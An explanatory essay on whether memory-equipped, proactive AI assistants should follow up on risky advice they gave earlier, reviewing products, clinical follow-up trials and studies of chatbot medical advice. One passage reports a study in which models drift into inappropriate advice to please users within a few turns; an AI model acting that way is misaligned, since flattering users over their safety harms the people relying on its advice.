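# Should AI assistants with memory follow up on risky advice they gave earlier?

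## What following up on earlier advice means

Many people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice on things like what to take for a sore back, whether to sign a lease, or how to word a complaint to an employer. For most of these products' short history, each conversation started from nothing, so the assistant had no way to go back and find out whether the user had acted on its advice or what had happened as a result. Assistants now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, and some send messages without being prompted. An assistant with both abilities could ask how something it recommended last week turned out, or say that the recommendation was a mistake. Clinicians routinely follow up with patients in this way, but whether AI assistants should do so is a newer question.

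A *follow-up* is anything an assistant later says, on its own initiative, about advice it gave earlier. A follow-up that asks what the user did or how things went is a *check-in*, and one that tells the user the earlier advice was wrong or no longer holds is a *correction*. Some follow-ups are neither, such as a reminder that a painkiller is for short-term use. Following up matters most for risky advice, meaning advice that could seriously harm the user who acts on it. Such advice can be wrong, but it can also be sound and carry a known danger, as the recommendation of almost any medicine does.

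Because the assistant must act "on its own initiative", even a candid answer to a user who comes back and asks "was that right?" is not a follow-up. Neither is a reminder that the user requested. ChatGPT already offers such reminders as scheduled tasks, and even free users can keep three active, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026. Anyone could set one to ask about their back in ten days, but they would have to see the risk on the day of the advice, and users who do need a follow-up least.

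Suppose someone tells an assistant about back pain, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen, an over-the-counter painkiller. For most adults, this is ordinary advice. Two weeks later, in a separate chat, the same person asks for help packing for a trip and mentions in passing that they take warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors prescribe to people at risk of clots and strokes. Warfarin slows clotting. Ibuprofen weakens clotting in a different way and also irritates the stomach lining, so taking both markedly raises the risk of serious internal bleeding.

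If the user started warfarin only last week, the advice was sound when the assistant gave it and has since become dangerous. If the user has taken warfarin for years and the assistant never asked about other medicines, the advice was bad from the start, and a better first answer would have made a follow-up unnecessary. In both cases, the user now needs the same correction.

An assistant without memory could still respond to a mention of warfarin by adding that people who take the drug should generally avoid ibuprofen. But a user could easily skim past such a general warning in the middle of a packing list. A follow-up connects the warning to a decision the user has already made. The assistant would say that it suggested ibuprofen two weeks ago and that, if the user is still taking it, they should stop and speak to a pharmacist or doctor.

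### Memory, and assistants that write first

Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation and can use in later ones. The product stores notes, a running summary or the old chats themselves, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input when the user writes again. One person's chats do not change the underlying language model. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the purpose as letting conversations "start from shared context rather than from scratch". According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can include past chats, details the user asked ChatGPT to save, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The product does not keep every detail, and users can correct or delete what it keeps, or turn memory off.

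Memory of this kind is now standard. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, checked the makers' help pages in September 2026 and found it in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, under varying conditions. Claude has it on by default on every personal plan, including the free one, but searching old chats requires a paid plan. Gemini offers it to adults with a personal account who let Google save their activity. The help pages may slightly overstate what the products do, as Vonk reported no noticeable memory when using a free ChatGPT account.

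Even with an excellent memory, a chatbot waits for the user to start a conversation. A *proactive assistant* can act or send messages without a fresh request each time. Writers on the subject often include this in the term "agent", which has a slightly different meaning. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) makes the usual distinction: a chatbot answers questions and retrieves information, while an agent also takes action for the user, such as sending an email it has just drafted. An agent that acts only on request, such as booking a flight when asked, is not proactive. Following up requires a process that runs between conversations and can reach the user, and the ability to do tasks like booking flights hardly matters.

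OpenAI took an early step in this direction in September 2025 with Pulse, a feature that did research overnight or in the background and delivered personal updates. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) justified the feature on the grounds that asking and answering is "limited by what you know to ask for". The same reason applies to risky advice, since a person who has never heard that ibuprofen and warfarin are a bad combination will not ask about it.

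### What the products do in December 2026

OpenAI launched its proactive assistant, called dots, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents", and each user gets one. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, contrasts the original ChatGPT, which people opened when they needed an answer, with a dot, which has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. Users can reach their dot through ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams or, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), by text message. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so what a user told ChatGPT before creating the dot can inform what it does.

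At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could use dots. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus worldwide, and to Europe (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Personal account holders must be 18 or over, and users can pause a dot at any time. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter and self-described skeptic about agents, describes setting up a dot with a few taps and typing in nothing further. The dot began sending unprompted notifications about things it had flagged, and Ortiz found them amazing.

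Meta's equivalent, Muse, was released to adults in the United States on September 8, 2026, three weeks before dots. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app, and "comes back when something changes or when it needs approval". It also makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details that a person mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, it remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Muse's critics mostly object to the purpose of its messages. Other companies are developing similar assistants. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) counts the startup Instinct, which messaged its users from the start, among the first of the current wave, and mentions a forthcoming Anthropic assistant called Duet.

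The abilities that follow-up needs already exist. A product that can recall a friend's nut allergy from a single remark has much of what it would need to recall a warfarin prescription, and one that sends a notification about an internet bill could send one about ibuprofen. The documentation does not describe combining them in that way. OpenAI's memory page covers sources, settings and deletion but does not mention revisiting advice that ChatGPT gave. Meta's announcement does not mention it either, though it comes close with an example in which Muse adjusts a training plan "as the rest of someone's life shifts". There the assistant revises its own earlier recommendation in light of new facts, but Meta presents this as a convenience, and the user has asked Muse to manage the plan. OpenAI's everyday examples for dots are an internet bill that has crept up, a television that is now $300 cheaper,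 apartment listings, a clash in a volunteer schedule and help with a side business. In the television example, the dot returns to a purchase the user made weeks ago, not to anything the assistant had recommended.

OpenAI does have another kind of safety outreach. A user can name a trusted contact, and after a conversation about suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, OpenAI may notify that person and encourage them to get in touch with the user. This message goes to the contact rather than the user, and it depends on the user's state, not on whether ChatGPT said anything harmful earlier. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may also draw on limited context from a user's history, even when the user has turned memory off.

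Dots may do things that the documentation doesn't mention. OpenAI says that they "find ways to help before you ask", and a dot with access to both the old chat and the pharmacy's emails might well flag the ibuprofen. But the user has no reason to count on it, and people outside the company can't easily hold OpenAI to something it hasn't promised.

### Three triggers and two channels

The simplest trigger for a follow-up is the passage of time. Every piece of risky advice has a *risk window*, the period in which the harm could still occur and somebody could still prevent it. For ibuprofen and warfarin, the window stays open as long as the user takes both, while for a bad lease it more or less closes when the user signs. An assistant prompted only by the passage of time has learned nothing new since it gave the advice. It has a record that the advice was risky and a guess that the window is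 still open, which is enough for a check-in but not for a correction. The wording of the check-in matters, because someone whose stomach has begun to bleed unnoticed could answer "How is your back?" cheerfully. Asking whether they still take ibuprofen, and what else they take, would probably reveal the warfarin.

In the packing-list chat, the trigger is instead a new fact that the user reveals. The user knows about both the painkiller and the blood thinner and has no reason to connect them, but the assistant might make the connection. If the user has connected an email account, the assistant could also learn a new fact when no chat is open, such as from a pharmacy's message about a warfarin prescription.

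The remaining trigger is the discovery that the advice was wrong when it was given, even though nothing in the user's life has changed. Suppose the user mentioned warfarin in the first chat and the assistant suggested ibuprofen anyway. Nothing the user does later is likely to reveal the mistake. A newer model might notice it when rereading the old chat, or the maker might learn that an earlier model had made the same mistake with thousands of people. In these cases the assistant or its maker learns of the mistake first, and the user may not be in a chat at the time.

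The assistant can then follow up through either of two channels. It can bring up the earlier advice in a conversation the user has opened, on any subject, or it can send an *unprompted message*, such as a notification or a text, when the user has not opened a conversation. Any trigger can go with either channel, as the back-pain case shows.

| Trigger | Remark in a conversation the user has opened | Unprompted message |
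|---|---|---|
| Time has passed and the risk window is open | On day five the user asks for a recipe. After answering, the assistant asks whether they still take ibuprofen and whether they take other medicines. | On day five a notification asks the same thing. |
| The user reveals a new fact | The user mentions warfarin while planning a trip. The assistant says in the same reply that the ibuprofen it suggested is dangerous with warfarin. | The user mentions warfarin and closes the app. A background check connects it with the ibuprofen an hour later, and the assistant sends a text. |
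| The advice turns out to be wrong | The assistant overlooked the warfarin in the first chat. Weeks later the user wants help with a cover letter, and the assistant first says that its earlier advice was a mistake. | The maker finds the error, and the assistant notifies the user that day. |

Following up is easiest to accept when the user mentions warfarin and the assistant answers on the spot, because the user is already reading, medicines have just come up, and the assistant has a definite reason to speak. It is more awkward in the recipe and cover letter cases, where the assistant has to change the subject. Notifications interrupt a person who was not talking to the assistant at all.

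### The strong form and the weak form

Under the strong version of the proposal, an assistant should message the user when its earlier advice still puts someone at risk, without waiting for the user to come back. Under the weak version, it only needs to raise the risk when the user returns.

The weak form needs memory and a check, when the assistant answers, of whether old advice bears on what the user has just said. Products that only answer questions could do this. The strong form also needs a process that runs between conversations and permission to send notifications, which so far are features of proactive assistants such as dots and Muse. It also needs better judgment about when a risk is real, because the user hasn't asked to hear from the assistant. Siegler, who likes these products, warns that an assistant that is too forward will annoy people until they turn it off. Users who silence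 an assistant because of trivial notifications will also miss important ones, such as the warning about warfarin.

The weak form does nothing for the person who took the ibuprofen and did not open the app again for a month, and someone who has fallen ill may be unable to open it. How much this matters depends on how often people come back and how long the risk lasts. Waiting for the next conversation makes little difference if the person uses the app daily and the harm builds slowly, but the follow-up could come too late to help an occasional user with a drug interaction.

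A person can also accept part of the strong form without accepting all of it. They could want the assistant to message them unprompted when it finds a dangerous mistake it made, but not want it to ask on day five how their back is doing. A correction gives the user information they lack, whereas in a check-in the assistant asks the user for information, at a time it chose, based on a guess that something may have gone wrong.

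## What follow-up achieves in medicine

Doctors and nurses keep track of patients in several ways, which correspond to different parts of the proposal for assistants. The one that takes the least effort is *safety-netting*, which means telling patients, when giving the advice, which signs should bring them back and how soon. A doctor recommending ibuprofen might tell the patient to stop the tablets and get help the same day if their stools turn black, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The doctor might also tell them to ask a pharmacist before combining ibuprofen with any new medicine.

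An assistant could put all of this in its first answer, without memory or notifications. But the patient would then have to remember the warning two weeks later and realize that it applies to the warfarin they have just collected. Some people will, and a follow-up adds nothing for them. Follow-up should therefore be judged by how much harm it prevents beyond what a good warning already prevents. That is probably less than it would prevent after a careless warning.

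Clinicians also follow up on test results. A doctor who orders a blood test on Monday may get the result on Wednesday, when the patient is at home and assumes all is well. Somebody at the practice has to see the result, decide whether it changes the treatment and reach the patient. This is medicine's nearest equivalent to a correction, but the practice knows a result is due, so staff can notice if it never arrives. An assistant that has suggested ibuprofen has no such result to expect, so unless it notes that a new prescription would change the advice, it has no record that the advice may need revisiting.

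Phone calls after a hospital stay and supportive messages after a suicide attempt are closer to check-ins, because the clinician makes contact on a schedule, usually without having learned anything new. Researchers have run many randomized trials of both.

### Telephone calls after a hospital stay

It is not clear whether follow-up calls improve patients' health after they leave hospital, though patients like getting them. Many patients run into problems in their first weeks at home, and a call from a nurse could answer questions and catch complications early. Cochrane's *Telephone follow-up by a hospital-based health professional after hospital discharge*, a systematic review from 2006, covered 33 studies with 5,110 patients. A hospital professional called within a month of discharge, and the researchers measured outcomes within three months. Some studies found benefits on some outcomes,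 but overall, patients who got calls did about as well as those who didn't, and the reviewers could not conclude that the calls were effective. No study reported any harm.

Those studies differed widely in who called, how often and what the researchers measured, and most were of low quality, so better ones could still find an effect. However, *Effectiveness of Synchronous Postdischarge Contacts on Health Care Use and Patient Satisfaction* (2025) found much the same in newer trials. It covered 13 studies of contacts within seven days of discharge, 11 of them randomized. Nearly all used the telephone, and most tested a single call. Across seven randomized trials with 7,075 patients, the calls made no difference to the share of patients back in hospital within 30 days (95% confidence interval from two percentage points lower to two percentage points higher). Five trials with 3,054 patients found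 no difference in emergency department visits either.

Eight of the 13 studies focused on patients the researchers considered higher-risk, which makes it less likely that the calls simply went to people who didn't need them. The reviewers suggest that hospitals reconsider calling every patient, and that reducing the use of emergency care may require combining several measures for the patients at highest risk.

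These results have two limits that matter for assistants. The trials could not have detected a small benefit, such as one readmission prevented for every 200 patients, which would be well within that confidence interval. A hospital might not pay nurses to make 200 calls for that benefit, but an automated message costs far less. Readmission is also a crude measure of success. A nurse who finds that a patient is bleeding will send them to the emergency department, and that visit counts against the call.

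A single general call a few days after discharge is much like an assistant's notification on day five asking how the user's back is. If calls from trained nurses to recent hospital patients produce no measurable drop in readmissions, routine check-ins by an assistant are unlikely to do much better.

### Letters and texts after a suicide attempt

The best-known positive result comes from a psychiatric study, *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001). Between 1969 and 1974, the researchers identified 3,005 people admitted to nine San Francisco psychiatric facilities in a depressed or suicidal state. They randomized the 843 who had refused further treatment or dropped out within 30 days. One group got short letters from the researcher who had interviewed them in the hospital, monthly at first and then less often, up to 24 over five years. The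 control group got no further contact. One letter said that the staff hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the patient. Such messages are now called *caring contacts*.

After two years, about 1.7% of the people who got letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of those who did not. After five years the figures were 3.9% and 4.6%, and by year 14 the gap had disappeared. The paper suggests that the benefit faded as the letters became rarer and then stopped.

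This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Only the two-year difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043), and that was on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The five-year comparison is also based on only 36 deaths in total.

Motto and Bostrom believed that contact would help only if it made no demands, so their letters avoided any hint that they wanted information or action from the patient. They thought that if the letters worked, it was by making isolated people feel that somebody was concerned about them. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back appreciatively. One called the writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and took the persistence as proof of sincerity. Only 11 of the 389 recipients asked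 for the letters to stop.

A check-in about ibuprofen works differently from the letters, because it prevents harm only if the answer leads someone to act. The letters are better evidence for a friendly "thinking of you" message, though such a message may mean nothing when software sends it.

Later trials of caring contacts have given mixed results. In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues pooled six randomized trials with 6,218 participants in four countries. People who received the messages made fewer suicide attempts in the first year. The one-year data on deaths and hospital visits were compatible with either a benefit or a harm. The editorial *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* notes that at two years, two trials had found a lower risk of suicide and one had found a higher risk. It argues that if the messages work,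 they probably work best for people like Motto's original patients, who had been in hospital and then refused further care.

The largest study found no effect on suicide attempts. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) followed a program that mailed nine cards over a year to people who had contacted the US Veterans Crisis Line, a suicide hotline. The trial enrolled 102,709 veterans and randomized only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the cards, which made no difference. To find out whether the cards helped, the researchers compared recipients with callers who had not been sent any, mostly because they had called before the program began. In the following year, 7.7% of recipients and 7.8% of the others attempted suicide.

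Reger and colleagues also report that recipients used more care, with a rate of outpatient mental health care about 19% higher than that of earlier callers. That finding depends on their statistical model, because in the raw figures a smaller share of recipients had used outpatient mental health care (71% against 75%). The program also started in June 2020, early in the pandemic, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

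Motto's letters came from someone who had spent two to four hours interviewing the patient, while the veterans had never met the person who signed their cards. This could explain the different results, although the two groups also differed in other ways. If it does, an assistant would have trouble reproducing the benefit.

An Australian trial points the other way. *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 804 people who had come to three Sydney hospitals after harming themselves. Both groups received usual care, and one also received nine text messages over a year that expressed concern and encouraged them to call a crisis service if they needed to. The recipients knew the texts were automated and that they couldn't reply. Over two years, the texted group had 22% fewer hospital visits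 for self-harm per person than the control group. Four people in the control group and none in the texted group died by suicide, but four deaths are too few to show an effect.

However, the share of people who harmed themselves again was nearly the same, at 24% in the texted group and 25% in the control group, and the first repeat came no later. The texts seem to have reduced how often some people came back, but not how many did. A few people with many episodes can change a rate like that. Stevens and colleagues also mention two earlier American trials, one of texts to military personnel and one of emails to veterans, which found no benefit. Still, their trial is the closest here to an unprompted message from an assistant, and it is some evidence that a message can help even when the recipient knows that no person wrote it that day.

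The newest meta-analysis is more positive, but it covers much more than messages. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) includes 36 randomized trials with 9,552 participants. Across the 23 trials that reported further suicide attempts, the interventions lowered the odds of another attempt by 28% (confidence interval 5% to 46%). Correcting for small studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the estimate to 16%, which was no longer statistically significant. Homan and colleagues consider that correction unreliable when trials differ as much as these do.

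Seventeen of the trials tested short courses of psychotherapy, averaging five sessions of about 80 minutes. Only 11 tested remote contacts such as calls, cards or letters, and the meta-analysis gives no separate estimate for them. It lists nine of those 11 as ineffective. However, two of the nine compared telephone calls with face-to-face follow-up, so finding no difference does not mean the calls failed, and small trials often miss real effects. In one of the two exceptions, a call one month after discharge reduced further attempts, but a call at three months did not. This is only one trial, but it fits the idea that a follow-up has to arrive within the risk window.

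Results look better when contact comes with practical help. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* pooled two trials with 984 patients whom emergency departments had admitted after suicidal behavior. Those who got more active follow-up were about half as likely to make another attempt within six months. In one of the trials, case managers kept in touch with patients, assessed their needs and encouraged them to stay in treatment. A large trial in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China combined an hour-long session with nine later contacts and found significantly fewer suicides, according to *Postcards in Persia*, a paper on a similar program. These few trials don't settle the matter, but they suggest that the contact itself matters less than what the person making it can do for the patient.

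### Automated check-ups

Software has been making check-up calls for some years. CareCall, a South Korean telephone service, makes weekly calls to people who live alone and talks with them for two or three minutes about their health and daily life. It began in November 2021 and reached about 6,000 people within a year. Its language model had no memory at first. In September 2022 the developers added a memory that kept short notes about each person's health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visited. The software could then ask someone with leg pain how the leg was, and it was meant to stop asking once they said their treatment had finished.

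*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared the versions with and without memory, using 1,252 call logs from 147 people and interviews with nine users. People who had the version with memory made roughly one more detailed remark every two calls, and the increase was clearest for health problems and medical care. They also reacted more warmly. They said slightly less about sleep, although it was one of the topics in the notes. Some people with chronic conditions got tired of answering the same question every week, and some worried about privacy.

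The researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random. They also left out 27 people in the memory group because the software had never referred back to anything they said. People who talk more give the software more to refer back to, so this exclusion alone could account for some of the difference. The study measured what people disclosed but did not measure whether they stayed healthier.

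Public officers monitored recordings of CareCall's calls and contacted anyone who mentioned a health problem, skipped meals or slept badly, as well as people who failed to answer several calls in a row. The software gathered information for officials who could act on it. Current models would surely hold a better conversation than CareCall's, which is now several generations old, but a consumer assistant that learns the same things usually has nobody to pass them to.

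*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, a newer well-being app with an AI chatbot, though the trial is less relevant to follow-up than the title suggests. It involved 486 students at three American institutions in the fall of 2024. Half got the app for six weeks and half went on a waiting list. The students with the app reported more positive feelings, less loneliness and somewhat greater resilience. The gains were small, and the app had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

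"Proactive" here means that the app tries to build up well-being before a student is in distress. Flourish has memory and can send daily reminders and check-in messages to students who opt in, but it also offers exercises, badges and weekly reports, and the trial can't separate the effects of these features. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make any app look better. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and another advises it and holds shares. The trial shows that an app with these features can modestly improve students' mood over half a semester, but it did not test whether a message about last week's advice prevents harm.

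### Follow-up as continuity of care

In the trials, follow-up is an addition to ordinary care, such as a call or a series of letters. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a different tradition, in which clinicians manage a patient's condition from one visit to the next. It criticizes most health agents for handling each question in isolation, and says developers tend to treat long-term support as storing and retrieving old conversations.

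Their framework, which draws on about 40 earlier studies, has four layers. *Coherence* means keeping a consistent account of the person's history, including the reasoning behind earlier advice. *Continuity* means acting on that account over time. *Adaptation* means revising it when circumstances change or an earlier assumption proves wrong, and *agency* means adjusting how much the agent takes the lead. Follow-up belongs to continuity. An agent should keep track of unresolved concerns, plans and decisions, and raise them again because of what it knows about the person's history and risks. The framework contrasts this with "generic prompts", a term that fits many discharge calls.

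One of their examples is a patient going home after treatment for heart failure. The agent has the discharge plan and tracks the patient's weight, medicines and symptoms. One missed dose might mean little, but missed doses together with rising weight can mean fluid is building up, so the agent raises the two together. It checks in often during the dangerous first weeks and less often once the patient is stable. The clinicians can see the same timeline, and when they change the treatment, the agent changes its recommendations.

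The back-pain case would need several of these layers at once. The assistant would have to remember why it thought ibuprofen was safe (the user had mentioned no other medicines), notice that the reason no longer held, and then decide how firmly to speak. Lin and colleagues recognize that initially reasonable advice can cause trouble if the agent skips the second step and keeps treating the advice as settled. They also caution that an agent that constantly directs people can erode their confidence, while one that always defers may leave risks unaddressed.

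Lin and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it on patients. Its suggested measures of success mostly concern the agent's conduct, such as whether it systematically returns to unresolved concerns. An agent could do that perfectly and still achieve no more than the discharge calls did. But the proposal identifies a plausible reason the discharge calls failed, which is that giving everyone the same call on day three makes little use of what the hospital knows about each patient.

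### Where the comparison breaks down

A clinician who calls a patient has usually examined them or can read the notes of someone who has, while an assistant has only what the user typed. It may not know the user's age or other medicines, whether they took the ibuprofen, or whether the bad back was theirs or their father's. Connected email and health apps would fill some of these gaps for users who allow it. The remaining gaps make the assistant more likely to ask about risks that don't exist and to overlook real ones.

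Clinicians also follow up with a defined group of people. Hospital staff know who went home this week, and everyone on that list was recently ill enough to be admitted. The suicide-prevention trials enrolled people at very high risk, and about 8% of the veterans in Reger and colleagues' study attempted suicide within a year. Suppose a follow-up message lowers the risk of harm by a fifth. If 8% of recipients would otherwise come to harm, it takes about 60 messages to prevent one case. If one in 1,000 would, a rate still high for most everyday advice, it takes 5,000. An assistant has no such list and would have to pick out the dangerous conversations from an enormous number of harmless ones.

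A nurse who hears something worrying on a follow-up call can arrange a blood test, get a prescription changed or send an ambulance, and can ring again if nobody picks up. An assistant can mostly just give more advice, although agents such as dots might also help to book an appointment. How much this matters depends on the remedy. Someone who learns that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin can stop taking it without anyone's permission, so they need little beyond the correction. Someone who replies that their stools have turned black needs to see a doctor that day, and the assistant can't make sure that they do. A user's silence is also harder to interpret than a patient's, because the user may have turned notifications off.

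Clinicians are also professionally accountable. They can lose their licenses, and a particular person or practice is responsible for each patient. Even where the law on a doctor's duty to recontact past patients is unsettled, that person or practice has to decide what to do about a bad answer. A company that makes an AI assistant may be liable for its product, but nobody there is responsible for an individual user the way a clinician is for a patient.

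Some of the differences favor the assistant, most obviously cost. At ten minutes a call, a nurse would need more than 800 hours to make 5,000 calls, which no hospital would spend to prevent one injury. Software could send 5,000 messages for very little, so an assistant could follow up on risks that medicine could never afford to. But each message would still take up the recipient's attention, and even clinicians start to ignore computer warnings when they get too many, so low cost alone doesn't justify messaging everyone.

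An assistant may also have a word-for-word record of what it said, while a doctor's notes condense a conversation into a few lines. It can hear from the user far more often than a clinic does, and on any subject, so it can pick up details that a surgery's single call on day three could miss, such as the warfarin that came up in a chat about packing.

Follow-up by an assistant can also reach people whom no clinician is following. Motto and Bostrom designed their letters for patients who had left the health system, and someone who asks an assistant about a sore back may never have seen a clinician at all. A doctor who prescribes warfarin should ask about other medicines, but patients often forget to mention tablets they bought at a supermarket, so the assistant may have the only record of both drugs other than the user's own.

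## How often AI advice goes wrong and people act on it

A follow-up prevents harm only if the advice carried a serious risk, the user acted on it, the harm takes long enough that a later message can still help, and the message changes what the user does. The chances of these four conditions multiply, so if any one is unlikely, the follow-up is unlikely to prevent harm. If each were true half the time, a follow-up would prevent harm after only one piece of advice in 16. Researchers have often measured how much AI advice is wrong, at least in medicine, and a few have measured how many people follow it. They have hardly studied how often there is still time for a follow-up to help, or how often one changes what the user does.

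### How much of the advice is risky

Many bad answers start with something the user left out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Some participants in the trial used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites. Given the full scenario, the chatbots alone picked the right level of care 56% of the time and named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots picked the right level of care at most 44% of the time, about the same as the control group, and named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

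The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. As in the warfarin example, memory could help if the missing fact comes up in another chat. But the participants were acting out a written case, and the trial, which ran from August to October 2024, used models that their makers have since replaced.

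Two reviews of chatbot answers also used models that are now old. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* summarizes a February 2025 audit of 250 answers from five chatbots. The auditors rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. But they wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test*, they used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

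*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 more ordinary questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Doctors graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and judged between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe, meaning that they could harm a patient who acted on them. Only one doctor graded the answers to each question, so a second doctor might have disagreed with some of these judgments.

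Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses (52%) about two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), it *under-triaged* the patient, recommending less urgent care than they needed. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies.

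The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four written emergencies to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might, the models under-triaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to reply with a single letter. Every free-text answer scored as an error told the patient to get care that same day, which the scale counted as "within 24–48 hours" because it had no same-day option. In 60% of free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check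 or report. In those cases, a follow-up could ask whether the patient had checked.

Newer models seem to make fewer dangerous mistakes, though they still make some. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, mostly in March 2026. Nearly half of the roughly 1,670 answers recommended the wrong level of urgency, but 97% of these mistakes were too cautious. Only 23 answers, about one in 70, recommended too little urgency. All 23 were about emergencies, where they made up 5.5% of answers, and each advised care within 24 to 48 hours.

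The most recent test, *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), asked GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and other models about care for children, older parents and animals. The first answer was appropriate in 88% to 96% of cases for every model except a small open one, which scored 74%. Even when the user asked only neutral questions, the models went on to give inappropriate advice within five turns in 4% to 41% of the cases they had at first got right. Another AI model graded the answers, and two medical trainees checked a sample of 60 conversations.

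These error rates only approximate the rate of risky advice. They include usually harmless errors, such as sending someone with a mild sore throat to a doctor, and omit advice that a grader would mark correct but that could become dangerous later, such as taking ibuprofen for a sore back if the user then starts warfarin. Excluding questions that researchers wrote to mislead, probably between 1% and 13% of answers could directly harm someone, depending on the model, the subject and the grader.

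### How many people act on it

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people who broadly resembled the UK population. In July 2025, most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether they told the model to stress safety, whether they told it to give concrete steps, and whether they let it see personal details the participant had provided. A control group talked to the model about hobbies.

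The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% took part. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two variations made no reliable difference. People who had discussed their health were more likely to follow the advice (73%) than those who had discussed their careers (65%).

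People were not noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. An AI model graded how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming each conversation's main advice was. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice they got. If users aren't more careful when a mistake would do more harm, their caution is not a reliable safeguard against an assistant's worst advice.

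But the 75.6% rate applies to mostly safe advice. An automated checker screened every message from GPT-4o and replaced any it flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all the model's messages potentially harmful. Without the checker, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one of these. The figures exclude any harmful messages the checker missed. Nobody has measured how many people follow dangerous advice, and it would be unethical to give people dangerous advice in a trial to find out. An assistant that checks in could find out by asking people what they did with advice they had already received.

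The figure also relies on self-reports, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. A yes could cover a conversation with several suggestions, so it doesn't show that the person followed the riskiest one.

The second session was much like a check-in, so it shows what an assistant could learn from one. A quarter of people reported that they had not followed the advice, and a correction would matter less for them. The session gave much weaker evidence of whether the advice was good. People who had followed it rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than people who had not, but people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies also gave higher ratings. Discussing a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse at first than discussing a hobby did, but by the second session there was no difference.

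About 6% to 8% of participants crossed a questionnaire's threshold for depression or anxiety between the two sessions, with similar rates in every group. An assistant that checked in on its users would also hear from such people, and without a comparison group it might easily conclude that its advice had harmed them. Its users would also be less likely to reply than the participants, whom Luettgau and colleagues paid £18 an hour for the second session.

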